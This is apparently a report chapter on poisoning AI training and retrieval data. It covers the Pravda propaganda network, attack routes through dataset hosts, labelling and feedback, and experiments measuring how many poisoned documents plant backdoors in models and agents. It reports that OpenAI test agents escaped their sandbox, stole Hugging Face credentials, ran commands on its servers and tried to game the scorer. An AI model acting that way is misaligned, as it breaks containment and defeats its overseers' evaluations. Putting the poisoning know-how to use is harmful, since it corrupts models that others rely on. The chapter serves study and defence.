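Timing is the simplest clue to whether a false claim came from retrieval or training, because retrieval can pick up a page within hours. A link to the page in the answer is also evidence of retrieval, although the model may also have learned the claim elsewhere. The clearest test is to turn off search and ask again. If the model still makes the claim, it either learned it in training or made it up. Researchers can easily run this test on a model they host themselves, but a public chatbot may not let them turn search off.

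### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model, puts its output that year at more than 3.6 million articles. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only copies content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read it, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of its sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

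In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) reported this under a headline about flooded training data, but quoted NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.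 Their sample was small, and five of its 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see such claims.

Nearly all the links to Pravda came up in answers to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. If grooming had succeeded, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions. This is a good argument against Pravda having influenced chatbots in general, but a weaker one against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can choose topics nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason, and Lawfare attributes some of the chatbots' failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt them.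 Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be true explanations, and both concern retrieval.

Pravda's history in Common Crawl also points to retrieval. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive in November 2024. A chatbot available the following spring could have learned very little from so few pages. This isn't conclusive, because companies also run their own crawlers, but together with the visible links it makes retrieval a much better explanation than training for the 2025 findings.

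It may not explain every false answer. By the percentages Alyukov and colleagues report, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while almost all the links to Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The others may have relied on different websites or on something the model had learned, but the experiment could not show which.

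Later models may be more exposed. By November 2025, the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the English Pravda site, which is easy to crawl because it publishes a full directory of its pages. That is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, but it could be a large part of a model's training data on an obscure subject. DFRLab could not test whether any model had memorised these pages. The test requires a large open model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

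DFRLab did test older propaganda, by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023. So state propaganda has reached the training data of a major model. A chatbot built on the model wouldn't necessarily assert the claim, though, since a model can recite a text without treating it as true.

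The same test failed on Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in the training data. It could also mean that the model trained on the pages too few times to recite them. Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, failed for the same reason as advertisements. Its sites load their articles with a script, so Common Crawl saved empty pages.

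DFRLab considers retrieval the easier problem, because a company can block a bad website immediately, whereas removing what a model has learned requires expensive retraining. But in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. The study used 2,183 search results in nine languages, labelled by trained coders.

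Developers can also apply such a list before training. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under European Union sanctions from their data, and believed they were the first to filter state propaganda in this way. But Pravda's articles are copies, so removing its sites doesn't remove the originals or the copies on other sites.

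## Injecting data through dataset hosts, suppliers and user feedback

A developer who blocks every Pravda site from a crawl may still download the same text in somebody else's dataset, because a lot of training data never passes through the developer's own crawler. This data comes from platforms where other people publish datasets, from suppliers who write or label examples for a fee, and from users when a company trains on their ratings and reports. Each route has different people who can add or change data, and different checks on what they do.

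### Tokens and links that allow writing

On a platform such as Hugging Face, the owner of a dataset can edit it with an access token, a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. Some tokens allow only reading, while others also allow writing. Anyone who gets hold of a write token can make the same changes as its owner, which usually include adding examples, changing labels and deleting records. A stolen write token therefore allows data manipulation as well as injection.

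Tokens often leak when people publish code or data that contains them. The platform checks whether a token is valid, but this check doesn't identify who is using it.

Cloud storage has a similar weakness. The link an owner creates to share a folder can let people change and delete files as well as read them. A researcher who only wants to let people download a dataset can grant this wider permission by mistake. Everyone with the link can then edit the files, but people who only download them would not notice the extra permission.

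As with pictures on a lapsed domain, an edit affects only developers who download the data afterwards. Anyone with an earlier copy could find the change by comparing the two versions, but few people have a reason to do that.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They were meant to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and started reaching the internet on 8 July.

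Two days later, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then posted the credentials on a message board the agents had improvised. On 11 July, another agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processed uploads and made the platform disclose some of its own credentials. Agents then ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read parts of private datasets.

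The first explanations of the motive focused on cheating. OpenAI initially said that the models inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions and looked for secret information that would help them cheat. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's analysis and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

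METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reached a somewhat different conclusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the code in an unintended way.

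That makes METR's explanation more convincing, because agents that could already produce the answers had little to gain from stealing them. METR also had good evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. On either explanation, the agents were trying to read data and had no obvious reason to change what other people would train on.

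The agents did write to datasets on the platform. Besides the one they used to break in, they used a public dataset to send commands to the compromised machines, where a program collected them every five seconds and uploaded the results. They also copied private material into public datasets, including an archive from CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, which they encrypted and split into five parts.

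The intrusion at Hugging Face does not amount to poisoning. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still assessing whether customers' data had been affected. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), Hugging Face later found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to benchmarks, and that no unauthorised software change had shipped. Dubach adds that the agents may still have had write access. OpenAI confirms that they modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, which nobody merged.

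OpenAI uses the word "poisoned" for one of the agents' actions, but in that case it refers to software. The agents made an internal OpenAI server store their own package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the agents' package.

A less noticed part of OpenAI's report concerns training. The research model behind most of the break-in had trained during a period when agents could leave notes for each other on an internal server and reach the internet through it. The model may therefore have encountered text in training that nobody at OpenAI had selected. This was an accident, and the early notes were mostly requests for files or information. But whatever a model reads while attempting a task in reinforcement learning can affect what it learns, so an attacker who could write to such a server might influence the model without changing a stored dataset.

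The 14 credentials are probably the most worrying detail for dataset security. An attacker could have used them to poison any datasets those accounts controlled, without breaking into Hugging Face's own machines.

### Poisoned datasets for coding agents

A "poisoned dataset" can be one that attacks the computer processing it or one that corrupts the model trained on it. The dataset that the agents uploaded to Hugging Face was the first kind, and would have attacked the computer even if nobody had trained a model on it. Poisoning usually means the second kind, which has no effect until training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that developers download. A model file can contain malicious code that runs on the developer's computer, or the model itself can have learned a backdoor. A scan for malicious code can find the code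 but not the backdoor, because the backdoor is only a pattern in the model's parameters.

The difference is smaller for coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The immediate result of a backdoor in a chatbot is bad text, but a coding agent with a backdoor might run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. This is called remote code execution, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that other developers can use or train further. Microsoft's warning is about what such data can do, and the experiments below also took place in laboratories, not against real suppliers.

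An attacker's access depends on what they supply. A contributor to an open dataset controls only their own examples, and the developer still has to choose to train on that dataset. Someone who publishes a checkpoint controls everything done to the model before its release.

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes research on these routes, including contributing poisoned examples to a trusted open dataset. The researchers found that attackers could easily plant stealthy backdoors in AI agents. They compare the problem to SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two incidents in which attackers hid malicious code in trusted software. People can inspect code, but developers often treat large datasets and model parameters as black boxes. Both of those attacks got past the people who were supposed to check the code, but a reviewer who suspects a program at least knows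 what to look for.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a test of backdoors in coding agents that covers supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning on only 100 to 200 different tasks. An attacker who controlled both of these post-training steps would be in the position of someone who supplies a finished checkpoint, and so much better placed than an occasional contributor.

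The researchers measure stealth by comparing the backdoored model with a clean one on two benchmarks of ordinary coding tasks. A customer would probably run the same kind of check before adopting a new model. It can reveal poisoning that makes the model worse at coding, but not a well-hidden backdoor.

Attackers can also inject data through benchmarks. Some experimental coding agents rewrite their own tools and keep the changes that improve their benchmark scores. The benchmark then works much like training data, and whoever writes its tasks can influence the agent even if the underlying language model never changes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, a 2026 study, tested whether poisoned benchmarks could make such agents write insecure code for later users.

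The attack failed completely on one of the agents tested when that agent could pass the tests without including the backdoor. The agent did not develop tools that inserted the backdoor by default with either of two language models, though one of the models twice produced a more cautious tool that reproduced the backdoor only where the existing code already contained it. In another case, an agent did end up giving otherwise correct code a hidden route for sending data out. Two further combinations of agent and model identified the missing feature as the reason they kept failing the tests, but did not start adding it routinely within four generations of changes.

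A subtler benchmark led agents to choose a permissive way of reading a common type of file when a safer one would have been enough for the tasks. This may be the more realistic danger, because human programmers make the same choice and a reviewer could easily mistake it for ordinary carelessness.

### Poisoning through labels and preferences

A labelling contractor can influence a model without writing any of the text it trains on. In preference learning, the contractor may only have to choose the better of two answers. A common method fits a reward *r* to each answer so that

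P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people prefer A three quarters of the time, the fitted rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they choose each answer equally often, the difference is zero.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and in 100 of them the only important difference is that one answer recommends a certain brand of camera. Honest raters are evenly split on these. A dishonest supplier adds 100 similar comparisons, only 0.1% of the original total, and always picks the answer with the brand. The brand now wins 150 times out of 200, so recommending it raises the reward by about 1.1. If there had been 10,000 honest comparisons of this kind instead of 100, the supplier's 100 would have raised the reward by only 0.02.

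The dictionary attack showed the same pattern, as rare words were much easier to shift than common ones. The calculation is simplified, because a real reward model uses the same parameters for many subjects, so a bias towards one brand could weaken as the model learns from other comparisons, or spread to products the attacker never mentioned.

Developers can check labels by giving the same comparison to several people and taking the majority view. This works well when there is a clear right answer, but less well for matters of taste or opinion, where a propagandist or an advertiser might be happy with a small shift. If honest raters choose correctly 95% of the time, one dishonest rater in a group of three gets the wrong answer through only about 10% of the time. But if each honest rater is equally likely to choose either option, the dishonest rater's choice wins 75% of the time. Hidden test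 questions with known answers have the same limitation, since a contractor can answer those honestly and lie only about a target topic, such as cameras.

Ordinary users have less control over labels than contractors do, but sometimes more control over content. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has usually written the prompt too, so they can choose its subject and wording. A developer can discard feedback that looks suspicious, but can't have three other people check every user's rating.

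### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

The closest real case to the spam-filter experiments is Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on experience at Google, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

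The Gmail attackers used false labels to get spam through the filter, whereas the dictionary attack used correctly labelled spam to make a filter block legitimate mail. Under the three-axis classification, the Gmail attack was a causative integrity attack. It resembles the "pseudospam" attack in Nelson's thesis, which depended on somebody mistaking the attack emails for ham. With a "not spam" button, spammers who control some of the receiving accounts can label the emails as ham themselves.

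The SpamBayes formula gives an idea of how much effect false labels can have, although Gmail's filter is much more complicated. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and one word from a sales pitch appears in 40 of the spam messages and no ham. The word's score is 0.99, which marks it as a strong sign of spam. If the filter then trains on 100 more messages that contain the word and are falsely labelled "not spam", the score falls to 0.29, and the word becomes a sign of legitimate mail.

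The attempts also partly answer Mason's doubt that spammers would bother to poison a filter, since spammers clearly benefit from teaching it to accept their messages.

The attacks' effect on the filter is less clear, since Bursztein calls them attempts and gives no figures. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so an attacker who shifted one component would not necessarily have changed the final decision.

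Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data, or giving less weight to reports from people who file a lot of them. This raises the cost of an attack, but Bursztein describes busy black markets where attackers buy accounts and addresses. If each account may contribute ten reports, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts to file 100,000 false reports, which is expensive but possible.

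Another recommended check is to run the new filter alongside the old one and measure how often their decisions differ. This should reveal a sudden flood of false reports. A slow attack is harder to detect, because each week's filter may differ only slightly from the previous week's, even after months of drift. Bursztein's third suggestion, a fixed "golden dataset" that every new filter must classify correctly, handles slow attacks better because every filter is tested on the same messages. It works only if the dataset contains messages similar to the spam that the attackers want to get through.

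Users can also attack other people by falsely reporting good content as bad. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Such ratings poison the training data if a company trains a model on them. Bursztein warns against letting feedback lead directly to a penalty. Punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake praise is also risky, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to get them penalised or to hide their own activity.

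Some companies take labels from software instead. The security company Kaspersky has trained a spam model on message headers from its cloud network, labelled by its existing anti-spam engine, according to its research site Securelist. A false report from a user therefore does not directly become a label. But the new model can learn the engine's mistakes, so a spammer who gets a message past the engine may also get a mislabelled example into the training data.

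### How the routes compare

Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of attack would be caught, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the checks described above.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Control over the data | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted dataset | A write token for an account that controls it | Can add, change or delete any example or label in it | Good if somebody compares versions, poor otherwise |
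| Shared storage | A link that allows writing | Can add, change or delete any file the link covers | Poor unless the owner keeps logs or old versions |
| Open dataset | An account, and acceptance of the contribution | Full control of the attacker's own examples | Poor for a backdoor with a rare trigger |
| Published checkpoint | A developer who chooses to use it | Full control of the model up to that point | Poor in ordinary performance tests |
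| Paid labelling | A job with a supplier | Labels in the contractor's batch, and sometimes the text | Good on clear questions, poor on matters of opinion |
| User feedback | Many accounts for a large effect | Ratings or labels, and sometimes the prompt | Good for a sudden flood, poor for a slow campaign |

The best route for an attacker depends on the goal. Planting a backdoor requires control over the text, because the examples must contain both the trigger and the response. A stolen token or an open dataset can provide that control, but a "not spam" button is almost useless unless the attacker also writes the messages. An attacker who only wants to shift a model's judgement can do so with labels alone, but needs enough of them to outweigh those from honest people on similar examples.

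## How much injected data is needed, and what it achieves

In the camera example, 100 dishonest ratings had a large effect when there were 100 honest ones on the same subject, and almost none when there were 10,000. Many experiments on poisoning language models have been based on a similar assumption, that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Whether a larger training set gives any protection depends on whether that assumption is correct.

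### Count and share in a simple filter

In SpamBayes, the word determines whether the number of attack emails or their share of the training data matters. In the earlier example, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones raised a word's score from 0.05 to 0.90. The word had appeared in 0.2% of the ham and none of the spam. With 100,000 ordinary emails and the word just as common, the same 101 attack emails would have raised its score only to 0.50. The attacker would need ten times as many emails to get the original effect, so for this word the share matters.

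In both cases, the score of a word that the filter has never seen rises from 0.5 to 0.995. The amount of ordinary mail makes no difference because none of it contains the word, so the score depends only on how many injected messages do.

A backdoor's trigger is usually like the unseen word. Clean data rarely contains it, so almost nothing in the training set counteracts the poisoned examples. This is only an analogy, because a language model doesn't count words the way SpamBayes does, but it fits most language-model experiments fairly well.

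### The 250-document experiment

The best-known evidence for a fixed count comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

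Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. A model that gives equal probability to 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

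The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this made no noticeable difference.

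Souly and colleagues then tried to teach a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when a large part of each batch (the group of examples used for one update of the model) was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that the number of updates that include poisoned examples also matters.

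These are limited behaviours. Making a model produce gibberish is a modern availability attack, but much narrower than the dictionary attack, because the model fails only when the trigger appears. An attacker might use it to make a chatbot useless on a particular subject. Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

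### Why more clean data may not help

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the training tokens, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment in a training set of 260 billion tokens, and 3.5 million in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, the attacker's work stays the same even though their share of the data shrinks. Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks get easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant the documents. This is only true if the extra data comes from places that strangers can write to. Adding licensed books, for example, gives an attacker no new places to plant documents.

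The conclusion also assumes that the count stays roughly constant well beyond the sizes tested, since Olmo 3 trained on 23 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment. For dataset size alone, this assumption seems fairly safe. The experiment shows only that the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents, so it might have risen from 100 to 250 undetected. Even if that trend continued, the threshold for 5.9 trillion tokens would be between 500 and 600 documents. It is less clear what happens when a model trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5.9 trillion tokens would suit a model with almost 300 billion parameters, and the Olmo 3 models are much smaller.

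The poisoned documents also have to get through collection and filtering, and the trigger has to be rare in clean text. If the trigger were a common phrase, the model would also train on all the ordinary documents in which normal text follows it, so 250 poisoned documents would probably not be enough to make it respond with gibberish.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens to backdoors after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their pretraining backdoors also did not survive post-training, although they tested this only on fairly small models and with supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier study they cite, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, but most of those that made a model comply with harmful requests did not.

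### Counts in fine-tuning

An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data has less further training to worry about. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. This result is limited because, for every poisoned example, they also included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that most directly contrasted with the poison therefore grew along with it, and only the unrelated clean data varied independently.

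*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a simpler behaviour, in which the poison teaches the model only to agree to a request. The threshold for this was about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to agree but then stopped without producing anything harmful.

Training an agent to take a harmful action took more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as learned if the action followed the trigger at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Close to the threshold, the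 result depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The number of injected examples needed seems to be roughly constant for a given behaviour and training method, but it can be 20 times higher for one behaviour than for another. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, which is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiment.

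Their runs do show that the share of poisoned data affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor took the harmful action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others took the action so often on ordinary requests that somebody would probably notice. The developer's clean data therefore helps an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

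### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case, in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, but training one copy of a model on another copy's output can still pass on the other copy's traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

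A second copy trained only on those 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A new model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without any clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

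With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were. The model still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, which was about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

The likely explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the training data gives no way to tell which of them goes with German. Training links the trait mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and nothing shows up later in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only feature that fits. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model:

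L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

*L* is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and closely matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives these results.

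| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

As clean data increases, L approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may partly explain why this number matters so much in pretraining, where clean text is always plentiful. That is a guess, because Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. The formula also does not cover some of their results, such as a different model learning the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

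The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In a small image classifier, adding clean digits raised the rate of triggered errors from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another experiment, the poison was examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 4.3% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned before training, 6.7% after training on the poison alone, and 15.7% after training on the poison mixed with clean answers.

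The effect depends on the kind of clean data, since the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. All the language models were small, and it is unclear how often a real training set would contain such well-matched clean data. Still, a developer who tests a supplier's batch by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data of the same kind.

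### A harmful action that survives post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the most complete test so far of whether a backdoor can last from pretraining to a finished product. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. This post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was a harmful action the attacker had chosen in advance.

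The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The agent ran 32 times on each test prompt. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs, first for a single try and then for at least one success in 32 tries.

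| Parameters | Ordinary-looking trigger: one try / 32 tries | Rare trigger: one try / 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.1% / 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% / 51.9% | 0.4% / 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% / 92.7% | 1.8% / 10.5% |

The paper's headline figures are for 32 tries at each prompt, so they greatly exaggerate the risk to one user making one request. For that user the relevant figures are 50.9% and 1.8%. The researchers prefer the larger figures because an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. That is reasonable, but 32 tries at one prompt are not the same as 32 users with different requests. If the rare trigger had been equally effective on every prompt, a success rate of 1.8% per try would have produced at least one success on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. An attacker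 who reached 32 users with different requests would therefore have a better than 10.5% chance of at least one success, probably around 40%.

Post-training made the planted action more frequent instead of removing it. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and it hardly changed after that. A base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, so it rarely produces the planted action even if it has learned to associate it with the trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and after post-training they almost never took the action without the trigger.

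The evidence on smaller amounts of poison is limited. The researchers reduced the poison rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one training run per rate. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the action still appeared within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. It appeared in only 0.07% of single tries. The action appeared even less often at the higher poison rate of 0.01%, which suggests that chance played a large part. In a separate set of runs, 50,000 documents produced the action within 32 tries on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. These single runs therefore don't show the steady rise with model size seen in the table.

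With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every size tested. This doesn't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, partly because these documents had only about 200 tokens each, instead of 1,680. The test with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, since they contained about 500,000 tokens in total. That amount of text was enough to create a reliable gibberish backdoor in a pretrained model, but it had almost no effect on a finished agent.

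### A planted preference that fades

Graf and colleagues got a different result when they trained models on the kind of text somebody might post in a comment. Their poison favoured one brand over its rival, for three pairs of companies. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. To measure the effect, they took pairs of answers that were identical except that the brand names were swapped, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand.

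Before fine-tuning, the poison worked well at every model size. At a rate of 0.1%, it raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points. The lower rates can also help test whether the amount of poison or its share of the training data matters more, although Graf and colleagues don't use them that way. The models were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models had more poison at any given rate. This allows comparisons between models with similar amounts of poison but very different shares.

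| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Share of tokens | Shift towards the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Within each pair of rows, the share differs by a factor of ten but the shift is about the same. At a share of 0.01%, by contrast, the two models shifted by 9.5 and 17.6 points. Model size varies too, which confounds the comparison, but the results suggest that the count also matters for a general preference with no trigger.

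Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect, and removed more of it from the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift in the 65-million-parameter model fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of its original size. The 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15% of their shifts, ending at 0.9 and 2.6 points. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept around 20%, but this was only about 3 points. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like natural text, fine-tuning removed the whole shift from the largest model.

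### Why did one kind of poison last?

Larger models kept more of the poison after post-training in one experiment and less in the other. The model sizes overlap only between about 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so the trend might reverse somewhere in that range. It seems more likely that the difference comes from what the researchers planted and how they planted it. Nobody has tested the possible explanations separately, so what follows is inference.

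The difference in measures can't explain much, because the harmful action also became more common with size when the researchers counted single tries. Counting a prompt as a success after one hit in 32 tries does make a weak behaviour look stronger, unlike measuring the change in average preference.

The variety of the poisoned data may be a better explanation. For the agent experiment, the researchers generated documents on thousands of topics in many styles. Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each brand, so at the highest poison rate they must have repeated each pair thousands of times. A model may learn an association that works in many settings from varied documents, but learn something closer to memorised sentences from repeated ones, which fine-tuning in a new format can easily displace.

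The agent experiment provides some support for this, because the researchers also tried a second way of writing the poison. They used the same amount of poison, the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same planted action, but the 32-try rates after post-training were only 3.2% for the ordinary-looking trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. The way the documents were written must therefore have caused most of the difference. The researchers suspect that the more effective version taught the model something like a fact, which clean post-training would not be expected to correct.

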